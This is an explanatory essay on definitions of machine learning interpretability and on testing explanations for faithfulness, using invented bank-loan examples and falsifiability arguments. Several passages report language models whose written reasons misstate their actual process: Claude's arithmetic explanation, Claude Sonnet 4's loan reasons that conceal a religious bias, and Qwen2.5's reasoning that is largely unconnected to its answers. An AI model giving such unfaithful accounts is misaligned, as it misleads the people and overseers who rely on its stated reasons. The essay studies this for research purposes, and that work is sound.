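# How to define the interpretability of machine learning models and test explanations against behaviour

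## What an explanation of a model is, and when it can be wrong

Interpretability is the extent to which people can understand how a machine learning model produces its outputs. The word also refers to the field of research that tries to increase that understanding. A machine learning model is a computer program whose workings come from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Banks use such models to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to estimate risk. Language models, which produce text, are also machine learning models.

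An explanation is any account of a model given to someone. It may be a ranking of the inputs, a name for an internal part, a diagram or a paragraph of prose. The model it describes is the target model, whose behaviour is the outputs it gives over a stated range of inputs, including deliberately altered ones. Mittelstadt notes in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the field has no agreed definition of "interpretability" or "explanation". But an explanation in any of these forms makes a claim about the target model that can be false.

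### What a trained network contains

Most of the models that people find hardest to explain are neural networks. A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through many small calculations, each performed by a unit called a neuron. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for one input. The weights stay fixed after training, so only the activations change from one input to the next.

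Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes how training, rather than a person, sets a language model's weights. The weights start at random values. The model predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. This cycle repeats trillions of times. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), developers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge.

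Anyone who has the weights can calculate the output for a given input, but that is just running the model. It doesn't forecast the outputs for inputs that nobody has run, which is what a bank or a hospital needs. Such a forecast is hard to read off the weights, partly because there can be billions or trillions of them, and partly because the effect of one weight can depend on the others, even in a single neuron. Suppose a neuron receives an applicant's income and debt, in tens of thousands of pounds, with a weight of 2 on income and −3 on debt, and replaces negative sums with zero. For an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 4, the sum is 8 − 12 = −4, so the output is 0. Raising the income to 5 makes the sum −2, and the output is still 0. For an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1, the output is 5, and the same raise increases it to 7. The weight on income is 2 in both cases,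 but the raise changes the output only for the second applicant. In a large network, whether a weight matters for a given input depends in this way on a great many other weights.

Single neurons are also poor units for interpreting a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, explains that many neurons respond to several unrelated features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. Quanta Magazine reports that some models contain several groups of parts that do the same job, and that when researchers switch one part off, others sometimes take over its function. A correct description of one part may therefore be a poor guide to what the model would do without it.

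### What people explain, and in what form

People who ask for an explanation of a model may want different things explained. An applicant the bank has refused wants to know about one output. A regulator wants to know about behaviour over many inputs, perhaps all the applicants in a year. A researcher may ask about an internal part, such as what makes a particular neuron active and how its activity affects later parts of the model. Mittelstadt's chapter calls explanations of particular outputs "local" and explanations of the model as a whole "global".

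A true explanation of one output can mislead someone who takes it as a description of the model's general behaviour. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. The bank's statement is correct for an applicant with $14,000 who is otherwise exactly like her. But her plan also assumes that the advice holds for someone two years older with a higher income, and that a balance above $14,000 is at least as good as $14,000. Either assumption can fail if the model's boundary between approval and refusal is irregular enough, and she cannot learn from the bank's statement whether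 it is.

Explanations come in several common forms. Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output, as in "income +0.4, age −0.1". The widely used method SHAP produces such lists. A label is a short description of what an internal part of the model does, for example "responds to mentions of Texas". People or other models usually write labels after training, by looking at the inputs on which the part is most active and noting what those inputs share. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) repeats a warning from the researchers who first automated labelling that a label may capture only something that tends to accompany what the part responds to, and may then fail when the data change.

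A circuit is a group of internal parts, with the connections between them, that carries out one task. OpenAI researchers found one in a language model they had trained with most weights held at zero to make it easier to interpret. The circuit closes a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Two neurons in an early layer detect the opening mark and its kind. A later component copies the kind to the end of the text, and the model outputs the matching mark. These parts could still do the task after the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they deleted the connections between these parts.

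Most people encounter explanations as free text, since a chatbot will give reasons for an answer on request, such as "I refused the application because the debts are high for the income." Researchers have also trained models to describe activations in prose. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents one such method and reports that the prose can be wrong. In one sample, the prose said the input contained a phrase about a white jacket, which it did not. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the input, but a mistake about the model's internal reasoning is harder to catch because there is no readable original to compare it with.

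### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that many authors had treated as one. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the target model reached its output. Plausibility therefore varies with the reader, while faithfulness depends on the model and does not. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a diagnosis in technical language, which may persuade a layperson while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning.

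A model can give a plausible but unfaithful explanation of its own arithmetic. When a user asks Anthropic's model Claude how it added 36 and 59, it describes the standard school method of carrying the one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a different method inside the model: one path computes the rough size of the sum, another computes the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but learned to do addition separately. They caution that their tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of what it shows may come from the tool.

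An older example shows the opposite case, an explanation that is faithful but implausible. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients without admitting them. One system, built from readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule is medically absurd, but it accurately described the system. Hospitals had been sending asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died, and the system had learned this pattern. Anyone who rejected the explanation because it sounded wrong would have missed the danger of using the system to decide whom to admit. The project's neural networks were more accurate than the rules, but the team decided against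 using them on patients because they had presumably learned the asthma pattern too, and perhaps others that nobody could see.

People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people at their work does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing and would get better at knowing when to trust the model, although the highlights have nothing to do with how it reached its answers. Faithfulness therefore has to be judged from indirect evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of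 Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that the available measures of faithfulness rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary with the task and the model.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, and researchers disagree about how to deal with explanations that are only partly faithful. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the model completely would make the model unnecessary. She concludes that for high-stakes decisions people should build models simple enough to understand directly. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that every explanation loses information, but they ask for a measure of how faithful it is, for which tasks and over which inputs. They add that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable"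 also needs testing. Their proposal seems more usable for models that already exist, provided the tester knows which cases the explanation gets wrong. As Rudin points out, an explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time. The average alone does not show which cases those are.

### Two explanations of one loan model

In an invented example, a bank's model approves every applicant who earns £40,000 or more and refuses everyone else. Two analysts who cannot see inside the model each offer an explanation. Explanation A is that it approves people who earn at least £40,000, and explanation B is that it approves people who own a home. Among 100 ordinary applicants, income and home ownership mostly go together.

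| | Owns a home | Owns no home |
|---|---|---|
| Earns £40,000 or more | 55 | 3 |
| Earns less than £40,000 | 2 | 40 |

A leads to the correct forecast for all 100 applicants, and B for 95. B leads to the wrong forecast for every applicant with a high income and no home, and for the two homeowners with low incomes.

B is easy to believe, perhaps easier than A for a loan officer who thinks of a house as security, and ordinary testing may not show that it is false. If a tester draws 20 applicants at random from a large population with these proportions, the chance that B predicts every decision correctly is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent. Applicants from the two large groups fit both explanations, so only people with a high income and no home, or a low income and a home, can help the tester distinguish A from B. The tester can create such a case by taking an approved applicant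 who earns £60,000 and owns a home, changing only the housing entry to "none", and running the model again. The altered application is a counterfactual input, which is an input that someone has changed in a chosen way to see whether the output changes. If B were true, the model would now refuse, but it approves, so B is false. Cutting the income to £50,000 instead would not have distinguished the explanations, because both would still have predicted approval. The result does not prove A, since a rule based on the tax that the applicant pays would have passed the same test.

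*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving applicants altered inputs as explanations. For example, the bank would tell someone it refused on £30,000 that £45,000 would have brought an offer. Here, we instead use altered inputs to test an explanation that someone has already given.

Rudin describes a real dispute of this kind. COMPAS is a proprietary model that forecasts whether a person will be arrested again, and American courts use it in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the COMPAS scores with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a rule based on race can reproduce much of the output of a model that does not use race. Rudin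 thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS is such a model, but does not show that it is.

Pairs of altered inputs can also reveal what a free-text explanation leaves out. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave language models two versions of loan applications and compared both the decisions and the written reasons. In one pair, the versions differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. Both times it cited the same ratio of debt to income, once as a decisive problem and once as a concern outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Either explanation would satisfy a reader who saw it alone. A single pair is weak evidence because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues stress, a language model can give different answers to an identical input on different runs. But chance reversals should go about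 equally often in each direction, and over 2,500 applications the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The effect is small, but the written reasons mostly concealed it, since only 12.4 percent of the responses gave religion as a consideration where the decision changed.

Explanation B could fail because it ruled out the approval of a high earner without a home. A vaguer account, such as "the model weighs the applicant's financial position", is consistent with any decision the model makes, whether about the people in the table or about counterfactual inputs. Anyone who calls a model interpretable, or an explanation good, therefore needs to say what the claim rules out and how someone else can check it, whether by forecasting the model's outputs from the explanation (simulatability) or by changing an activation inside the model and observing the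 effect (an intervention).

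## The main definitions of interpretability and what each rules out

Researchers have proposed many definitions of interpretability, some of which almost any model or explanation would satisfy. A definition that every model satisfies cannot support the claim that a particular model is interpretable. The definitions differ most clearly on explanations that are true or readable but not both. The four cases below are invented, and all concern a bank.

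In the first case the target model is linear, which means that it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 weights, and its output is a credit score. In the other three cases the target model is a neural network that approves or refuses applicants on the basis of 20 yes-or-no answers, such as whether the applicant owns a home. Someone offers one of three explanations of this network:

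- The lookup table lists the network's decision for every possible application, which takes 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576, rows.
- The false story is a fluent paragraph according to which the network approves homeowners because a house is security for the loan. In fact the answer about housing has no effect on the network's output.
- The opaque program is a second neural network. It always gives the same output as the target model, but it calculates that output differently and is just as hard to read.

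### Transparency and explanation after the fact

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton observed that many papers claimed interpretability without defining it, and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. Three of them are kinds of transparency, meaning some understanding of how the model works.

A model is simulatable, in Lipton's strict sense, if "a person can contemplate the entire model at once". In practice, a person should be able to take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. This is stricter than the sense now in wider use, in which a person forecasts the model's outputs from an explanation. The linear model needs 1,000 multiplications and 999 additions for each applicant. At ten seconds each, these would take about five and a half hours, so the model fails on most views of what is reasonable. Lipton therefore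 denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by nature, since a large one may be less transparent than a small neural network. He also notes that a large model may need little work to produce one output. If the bank replaced its network with the lookup table, a person could find a single row but could not contemplate all million rows at once.

Decomposability requires that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It rules out models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs, so the linear model passes only if someone can say in plain words what each of its 1,000 inputs is. Even then, the weights can mislead. Lipton points out that a model may associate vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable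 machine learning*, give an example from a lawsuit over admissions to Harvard. The university's own analysts fitted a logistic regression, a close relative of the linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, and found a weight of −0.418 for Asian applicants who were not from low-income families. When an expert on Harvard's side accounted for certain other variables, the effect of race was no longer statistically significant, so two easily read results pointed to opposite conclusions.

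Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, one can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, even on new data. Deep neural networks have no such guarantee, so this definition rules them out. But a linear model with a million anonymous inputs would still qualify, so knowing that a model meets the definition is of little help in predicting how it will treat an applicant.

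Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, defends large linear models against part of this criticism. In a linear model, the same change in an input changes the output by the same amount for every applicant. Someone who could never calculate a score by hand can therefore still read from one weight how much an extra £10,000 of income would add to the score. This isn't possible in a neural network, where the effect of extra income can depend on the applicant's debts. Räz concedes that people understand a model's overall behaviour less well as the number of inputs grows, and he treats interpretability as a matter of degree. For questions about one input at a time, this seems a fairer way to judge the model with 1,000 weights than calling it uninterpretable.

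Lipton's remaining category is post-hoc explanation, which is information extracted from a trained model that need not show how the model works. Examples are a written reason, a picture of what a network has learned, or a list of similar past cases. Lipton remarks that people are interpretable only in this sense, since we may decide by one process and explain our decisions by another. This definition rules out almost nothing, and all four cases meet it. Lipton warns that a developer who adjusts explanations until people like them may produce plausible but misleading ones, much as talk of "leadership" has disguised discrimination in college admissions. He therefore wants anyone who claims post-hoc interpretability to state an objective and show that the explanation achieves it. The false story could fail that requirement if, for example, the stated objective were to tell refused applicants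 what to change.

### Definitions that depend on a reader

For Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, interpretability is "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Taken alone, this excludes the opaque program but lets in the false story, because it does not require the explanation to be true. Doshi-Velez and Kim did not mean it to stand alone. They complain that much research relies on the attitude that "you'll know it when you see it". That attitude cannot settle, for instance, whether a model that uses few inputs is more interpretable than one that compares each case with a few stored examples. They propose three levels of evaluation:

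- Application-grounded evaluation gives the explanation to people doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether they do it better.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, which lay people can do.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It measures a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of inputs a model uses, and it depends on earlier experiments showing that the stand-in is a good one.

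The human-grounded tasks differ in whether they would expose the false story. In one, people choose the better of two explanations, and they might well choose the false story. In another, forward simulation, people receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is the right decision. Anyone who trusted the false story would predict the wrong output for homeowners whom the network refuses. In a third, people say what would have to change for the model to give a different output, and anyone who relied on the story would wrongly advise a refused applicant to buy a house. A "human evaluation" may be any of these tasks, so the phrase alone does not show that the explanation was true.

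Forward simulation is close to a definition usually credited to Been Kim and colleagues (2016), under which a model is interpretable to the degree that a person can consistently predict its result. This definition excludes the false story, provided the test includes applications on which the story and the network disagree. It counts the lookup table as fully interpretable. The other two cases depend on what help the person may use. Anyone with a spreadsheet can predict the linear model's output, and anyone allowed to run the network can predict its every decision without learning how it reaches them. Murdoch and colleagues rule this out in their account of simulatability, which requires that a person be able to "internally simulate and reason about" the model's "entire decision-making process". They think this is generally possible only when there are few inputs and the relationship is simple.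 Their example is a model that predicts strokes with seven if-then rules, which researchers derived from the records of 12,586 patients.

Murdoch and colleagues define interpretable machine learning more broadly, as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. They set three requirements. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data. Descriptive accuracy is how far the interpretation objectively captures what the model has learned. Relevancy means that the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem it cares about. The false story fails on descriptive accuracy, however many people it convinces. The opaque program fails on relevancy because it gives nobody insight. The lookup table describes the network's behaviour without error, but its relevancy depends on the audience. An applicant could look up her own row and the 20 rows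 that differ from it by one answer, but a regulator looking for a general pattern would learn little from a million rows.

The requirement of predictive accuracy rules out an exact description of a model that predicts badly, even though the bad predictions may be why an auditor wants the description. Murdoch and colleagues partly allow for this by giving descriptive accuracy more weight in audits.

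Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, separate explanation from interpretation. They argue that every neural network is already explainable by the usual standards of the philosophy of science, because one can derive its output from its inputs and weights, or describe the causal process that produces the output. Adding more neurons makes such an explanation harder to understand, but it remains an explanation. They define interpretation as "something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable". For example, one might take an explanation of a whole network that classifies breast tissue and narrow it to a single patient, or replace a variable called v with the words "radiologically white tissue".

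Erasmus and colleagues hold that an explanation must map accurately onto the world. The false story does not, so it is not an explanation and cannot be the result of an interpretation. Their definition also requires the explanation to have become more understandable, which depends partly on the person. Erasmus and colleagues accept that Sally may understand what John does not, so the linear model and the lookup table will meet this condition for some readers but not others. The opaque program would fail it for almost everyone, since it is no easier to understand than the network.

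*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, a review for physicists by Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), uses the same words in nearly the opposite way. It defines "interpretability" as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and "explainability" as the further ability to connect those workings to existing scientific knowledge. Explainability is therefore harder to achieve, and in general a model cannot be explainable without being interpretable. Erasmus and colleagues instead hold that explainability comes before interpretability and that every network is explainable.

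Gambhir and colleagues also describe a legitimate use for opaque programs. Physicists train networks to reproduce the predictions of slow simulations with far less computation, and they can accept a network that is hard to read because they already understand the physics in the simulation. The bank has no such understanding of its target model.

### Two attempts at testable definitions

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that studies the internal workings of networks. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set four conditions that an explanation must meet to belong to this branch. It must be model-level, concerning the network itself rather than the software around it. It must be ontic, referring to things that exist in the network rather than to convenient fictions. It must be causal-mechanistic, tracing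 the causes from input to output without a gap. It must also be falsifiable. These conditions rule out, among other things, statistical associations, statements of what a part is "for", and explanations that rely on the reasoning a chatbot writes out before its answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assign such accounts to other kinds of research without dismissing them as useless.

Their measure of success is explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is faithful, over a stated range of inputs, to the extent that the values it implies at each layer of the network closely match the actual activations. Behavioural faithfulness is weaker and requires only the same outputs. The lookup table and the opaque program are behaviourally faithful, but both fail the stronger test because the table has no intermediate steps and the program's steps differ from the network's. The false story fails both tests. The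 list of 1,000 weights passes both, because the linear model only multiplies its inputs by those weights and adds the results.

An exact copy of the network would match it at every layer without making it any clearer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can exclude the copy because they also expect an explanation to compress what it describes in a way that helps people understand it. They note that a zip file compresses data without obviously helping anyone understand it. But the definition then depends on the reader again, and they accept that the best explanation varies with the interpreter's concepts and purposes. They only conjecture that people can understand what matters in a network's behaviour at all, and they call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

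Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, try to keep the formal part of the definition separate from the part that depends on people. They imagine a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time, and call a model interpretable for that user if three premises hold:

- The model and the user agree on the concepts. If the user judges that an enlarged apple has increased in size, the model's score for size must rise too.
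- The output depends only on those concepts. If rotating the apple changes none of them, it must not change the output.
- The model combines the concepts in ways that the user can reason about.

Each premise has a mathematical test. In the simplest case, with one concept and one output, the violation score for the second premise is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the directions in which the output and the concept change fastest. Suppose a model works with two numbers, p and q, and the concept tracks p. If the output is 3p, the directions coincide and the score is 0. If the output is q, they are at right angles and the score is 1. If the output is p + q, the angle is 45 degrees and the score is 0.5.

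Barbiero and colleagues applied a general version of this test to the language model Qwen2.5, asking it for answers with written reasoning. The scores were consistently above 0.8, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible violation. The researchers conclude that the information behind the model's next word was largely independent of the information in the reasoning. But the test covers only very small changes around the model's current state, so it does not show what would happen if someone rewrote a whole step of the reasoning.

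The third premise is less strict than it looks. Barbiero and colleagues give a rule with a thousand conditions as an example of something no human can meaningfully process. But if the tester decides that users can reason about linear functions, the formal test is whether the output at any point equals the average of the outputs at two points equally far from it in opposite directions. A linear model with 1,000 weights passes this test just as a model with two weights does. To exclude the larger model, the tester has to add a limit on the number of concepts.

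The test also depends only on which outputs go with which concepts. The lookup table, the opaque program and the bank's network all give the same decisions for the same 20 answers, so they must get the same result. The false story fails on the second premise, because the network's decision can change while home ownership, the story's only concept, stays the same.

### The verdicts

In the table, a case "passes" a definition if, under that definition, it is enough to call the target model interpretable or the explanation good. For the three kinds of transparency, the lookup table and the opaque program count as models that the bank could use in place of its network.

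| Definition | Linear model with 1,000 weights | Lookup table | False story | Opaque program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton: simulatability | Fails | Fails on size, passes on time per output | Fails | Fails |
| Lipton: decomposability | Passes if every input has a plain meaning | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Lipton: algorithmic transparency | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Lipton: post-hoc explanation | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
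| Doshi-Velez and Kim: understandable terms | Reader decides | Reader decides | Passes | Fails |
| Kim and colleagues: consistent prediction | Passes with a spreadsheet | Passes | Fails if the test includes the right applications | Passes if the person may run it |
| Murdoch and colleagues: accuracy and relevancy | Reader decides | Reader decides | Fails | Fails |
| Erasmus and colleagues: a more understandable explanation | Reader decides | Reader decides | Fails | Fails |
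| Ayonrinde and Jaburi: explanatory faithfulness | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Barbiero and colleagues: three premises | Depends on the functions the tester allows | Depends on the functions the tester allows | Fails | Depends on the functions the tester allows |

### Whether anyone needs the notion

The philosopher Maya Krishnan thinks this disagreement is a reason to stop treating interpretability as a goal. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises her paper of the same name. Krishnan argues that definitions in terms of what people can "understand" are unhelpful because nobody has said what understanding an algorithm amounts to. It is also unclear whether people should understand the output, the inner workings or the justification for the output. These differ, since a causal account of a network may justify its output no better than a description of a person's firing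 neurons justifies their answer. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can check whether a formal definition captures it.

She also argues that people want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination. They can often pursue that aim directly, and if they insist on interpretability, they mistake one possible solution for the problem. In their loan experiments, Arcuschin and colleagues exposed a religious bias without looking inside the models, which supports her argument.

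Räz responds to the charge of vagueness by arguing that we can say clearly what interpretability means for a particular class of models, as he does for linear ones, even if no single account covers every class. Erasmus and colleagues find Krishnan's point about other solutions compelling, but they deny that it is a reason to give up on defining interpretability, especially when so many people confuse it with related concepts.

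Doshi-Velez and Kim's work suggests an answer to the argument about aims. They agree that interpretability serves other ends, but think people need it when they cannot list everything a system should be checked for. In the pneumonia project, a direct test would have caught the asthma error only if someone had thought to test for asthma, while the readable rule drew attention to it. Krishnan's advice therefore seems sound for harms people can name in advance, and weaker for those they cannot. She says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

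### Evidence and opinion

Under some of these definitions, an explanation fails only if a reader does not understand it or gains no insight from it. This is true of "understandable terms", relevancy and "more understandable", and of the "intuitive" explanations that decomposability requires. Researchers can survey readers, but the results are evidence about the readers rather than the model. If the bank retrained its network and kept the same story about homeowners, readers would find the story just as clear, even if it no longer described the network.

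Evidence about the model can refute the other claims. A wrong forecast counts against consistent prediction. Comparing an account with the model's behaviour can refute a claim of descriptive accuracy, or show that the account is too false to be an explanation in Erasmus and colleagues' sense. Measured activations can refute a claim of explanatory faithfulness, and calculation can show that a model violates one of Barbiero and colleagues' premises. A researcher can test Lipton's simulatability by timing a person as they work through the model, and algorithmic transparency by mathematical proof. Evidence can also refute a claim of post-hoc explanation once the claimant has stated a testable objective for the explanation.

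Even these definitions require someone to choose a time limit, a range of inputs, a degree of precision or a set of permitted functions. The linear model is simulatable if the time limit is generous enough, and the false story predicts well if the test includes only homeowners whom the network approves. Whoever makes the claim therefore has to fix these choices before running the test.

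## Defining interpretability by what it excludes

Most definitions of interpretability list what an interpretable model or a good explanation must have. In *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, the media arts researcher Fabian Offert (2017) instead concludes that researchers who want a more rigorous notion must consider it "precisely in terms of what it is not". His reason is that intuition influences judgements of interpretability without anyone noticing. People trust their feeling that they know interpretability when they see it, but they can't see anything in a network until someone has visualized it.

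For example, researchers can study what a neuron in an image-recognition network responds to by having a computer search for the image that makes the neuron most active. An unrestricted search often produces meaningless noise, so they add a preference for images that resemble natural photographs. The result is easier to recognise, but part of what the viewer recognises comes from that preference rather than from the network. Offert doubts that better pictures would solve the problem, because he regards the network's internal states as "non-concepts", which have no intuitive equivalent in the real world.

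Offert proposes finding and removing the intuitive assumptions that remain in the definition of interpretability. But every model could still meet a definition without such assumptions. A stricter reading of his proposal, which goes beyond his text, requires each claim that uses the word to rule out some possible observation.

### Claims that forbid something

The stricter reading follows an idea of the philosopher Karl Popper. In 1919, Popper described to the psychologist Alfred Adler the case of a child that he thought did not fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler immediately explained the case by his theory, without having seen the child. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men felt inferior, and the first needed to prove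 that he dared to commit a crime while the second needed to prove that he dared to attempt the rescue. Since the theory fits both acts, neither is evidence for it.

Popper contrasts this with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Astronomers photographed an eclipse in 1919 and found the shift. If they had found no shift, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concludes that a good theory "forbids certain things to happen", and that confirmations count only if the predictions could easily have failed. He adds that people must agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory. Like Adler's theory, the statement that a bank's model "weighs the applicant's financial position" rules out no behaviour.

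Leavitt and Morcos (2020) applied this standard to research on neural networks in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argue that the field relies too much on methods that build intuition from individual examples, and that this has in some cases led to illusory progress. They rank hypotheses about selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of input, from very weak to strong. On this scale, "this neuron matters for recognising dogs" is weak, because almost any effect would confirm it. A stronger hypothesis would be that removing the neuron makes the network worse at recognising dogs by a specified amount, without changing how well it recognises cats.

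Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask that interpretability claims have three properties. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could in principle prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the same mechanism appears in repeated runs and on inputs unlike the original ones. It is predictive if it specifies what will happen under conditions nobody has yet examined.

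Their main example is a neuron in a system that translates English into Spanish. When the neuron is active, the system uses the masculine "el" when translating "the doctor". In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron may respond to doctors or to men. If it responds to doctors, the system infers a person's gender from their profession, which may be a harmful bias, whereas if it responds to men, the system only expresses the gender given in the sentence. Both interpretations fit all the training data, but they imply different results for a sentence about a female doctor.

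Lee and colleagues rate four common families of methods on whether they are reproducible, falsifiable and predictive. They rate none of them as having all three qualities. Probing, which trains a small model to detect a property from the activations, comes closest, as they rate it reproducible and "maybe" falsifiable and predictive. Attention weights, which show how strongly a language model draws on each earlier word, fail on all three. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and a careful researcher could presumably make a falsifiable claim with any of the methods, because the form of the claim matters at least as much as the method used.

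### When any mapping is allowed

Researchers often say that a network "implements" an algorithm, meaning that its activations go through the algorithm's steps. To check this, they need a mapping from activations to steps. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle showed that such a claim is empty if any mapping is allowed.

Putnam's argument, from 1988, concerns an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets it out step by step:

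1. Take a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07.
2. Gravity and radiation keep changing the rock, so its complete physical state is never the same twice. Call its states in the seven successive minutes s1 to s7.
3. Let "A" mean "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and let "B" mean "s2, s4 or s6".
4. The rock now goes through the sequence ABABABA, exactly as the machine does.

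If the machine cycles through A, B and C instead, "A" can mean "s1, s4 or s7", "B" can mean "s2 or s5", and "C" can mean "s3 or s6". A suitable mapping exists for every machine of this kind, so it is true that the rock implements any particular one, whatever the rock does. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle makes a similar point about the wall behind him. Some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the structure of the word-processing program WordStar, so by the usual definition the wall is running WordStar.

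Chalmers replies that matching one run is not enough. To implement the machine, the rock would have to change to a state that counts as B whenever it was in a state that counts as A, however it got there. Putnam's mapping covers only the states that occurred, and implies nothing about what the rock would have done on a warmer day. The mapping also leaves out any states of the machine that did not occur during the seven minutes.

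This requirement excludes the ordinary rock, but Chalmers found that it still allows false implementations. One example is a device that outputs zero whatever number it receives, and that also has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it and a record of all past inputs. Under a suitable mapping, this device also implements a program that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero whatever the result. Chalmers excludes most such cases by dividing the abstract machine's state into parts and requiring the mapping to match each part to a separate region of the physical system. A false implementation of a machine with three parts would then have to triple in size at every step, making it about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps.

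Searle concedes that a tighter definition of computation could probably block the result about the wall. But he thinks a deeper problem remains, because a physical state counts as a step in a computation only if an observer assigns it that role. Chalmers answers that an observer may choose which program to ask about, but whether the system implements that program is objective. His answer seems sufficient for testing an explanation, provided the tester decides which mappings to allow before looking for one that fits.

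The same problem arises for neural networks, because if any mapping were allowed, every network would implement every algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) therefore defines implementation relative to a stated class of mappings. In one example, a network receives two pairs of objects and reports whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not match these steps to groups of neurons, but they succeeded once they allowed a rotation of the activations, which treats weighted sums of neurons as the units instead of individual neurons. A reader told that the network "implements" the algorithm therefore needs to know that the mapping could include rotations.

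### The three parts of a testable claim

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, proposes a general form for claims about a model. Whoever makes the claim specifies three things:

- a distribution of questions about the target model, which says what the explanation should answer and how much each kind of question counts
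- a class of admissible explanations, such as circuits of a certain size or rules with one condition
- a measure of error, which says how far an answer derived from the explanation is from the true one

The score of an explanation e is its average error, L(e) = E[D(t(q), s(q))], where q is a question drawn from the distribution, t(q) is the true answer, s(q) is the answer the explanation implies, D measures the error, and E averages over questions. The best explanation is the admissible one with the lowest score. People may choose the three parts to suit their purposes, but after that the score depends on the target model and not on anyone's taste.

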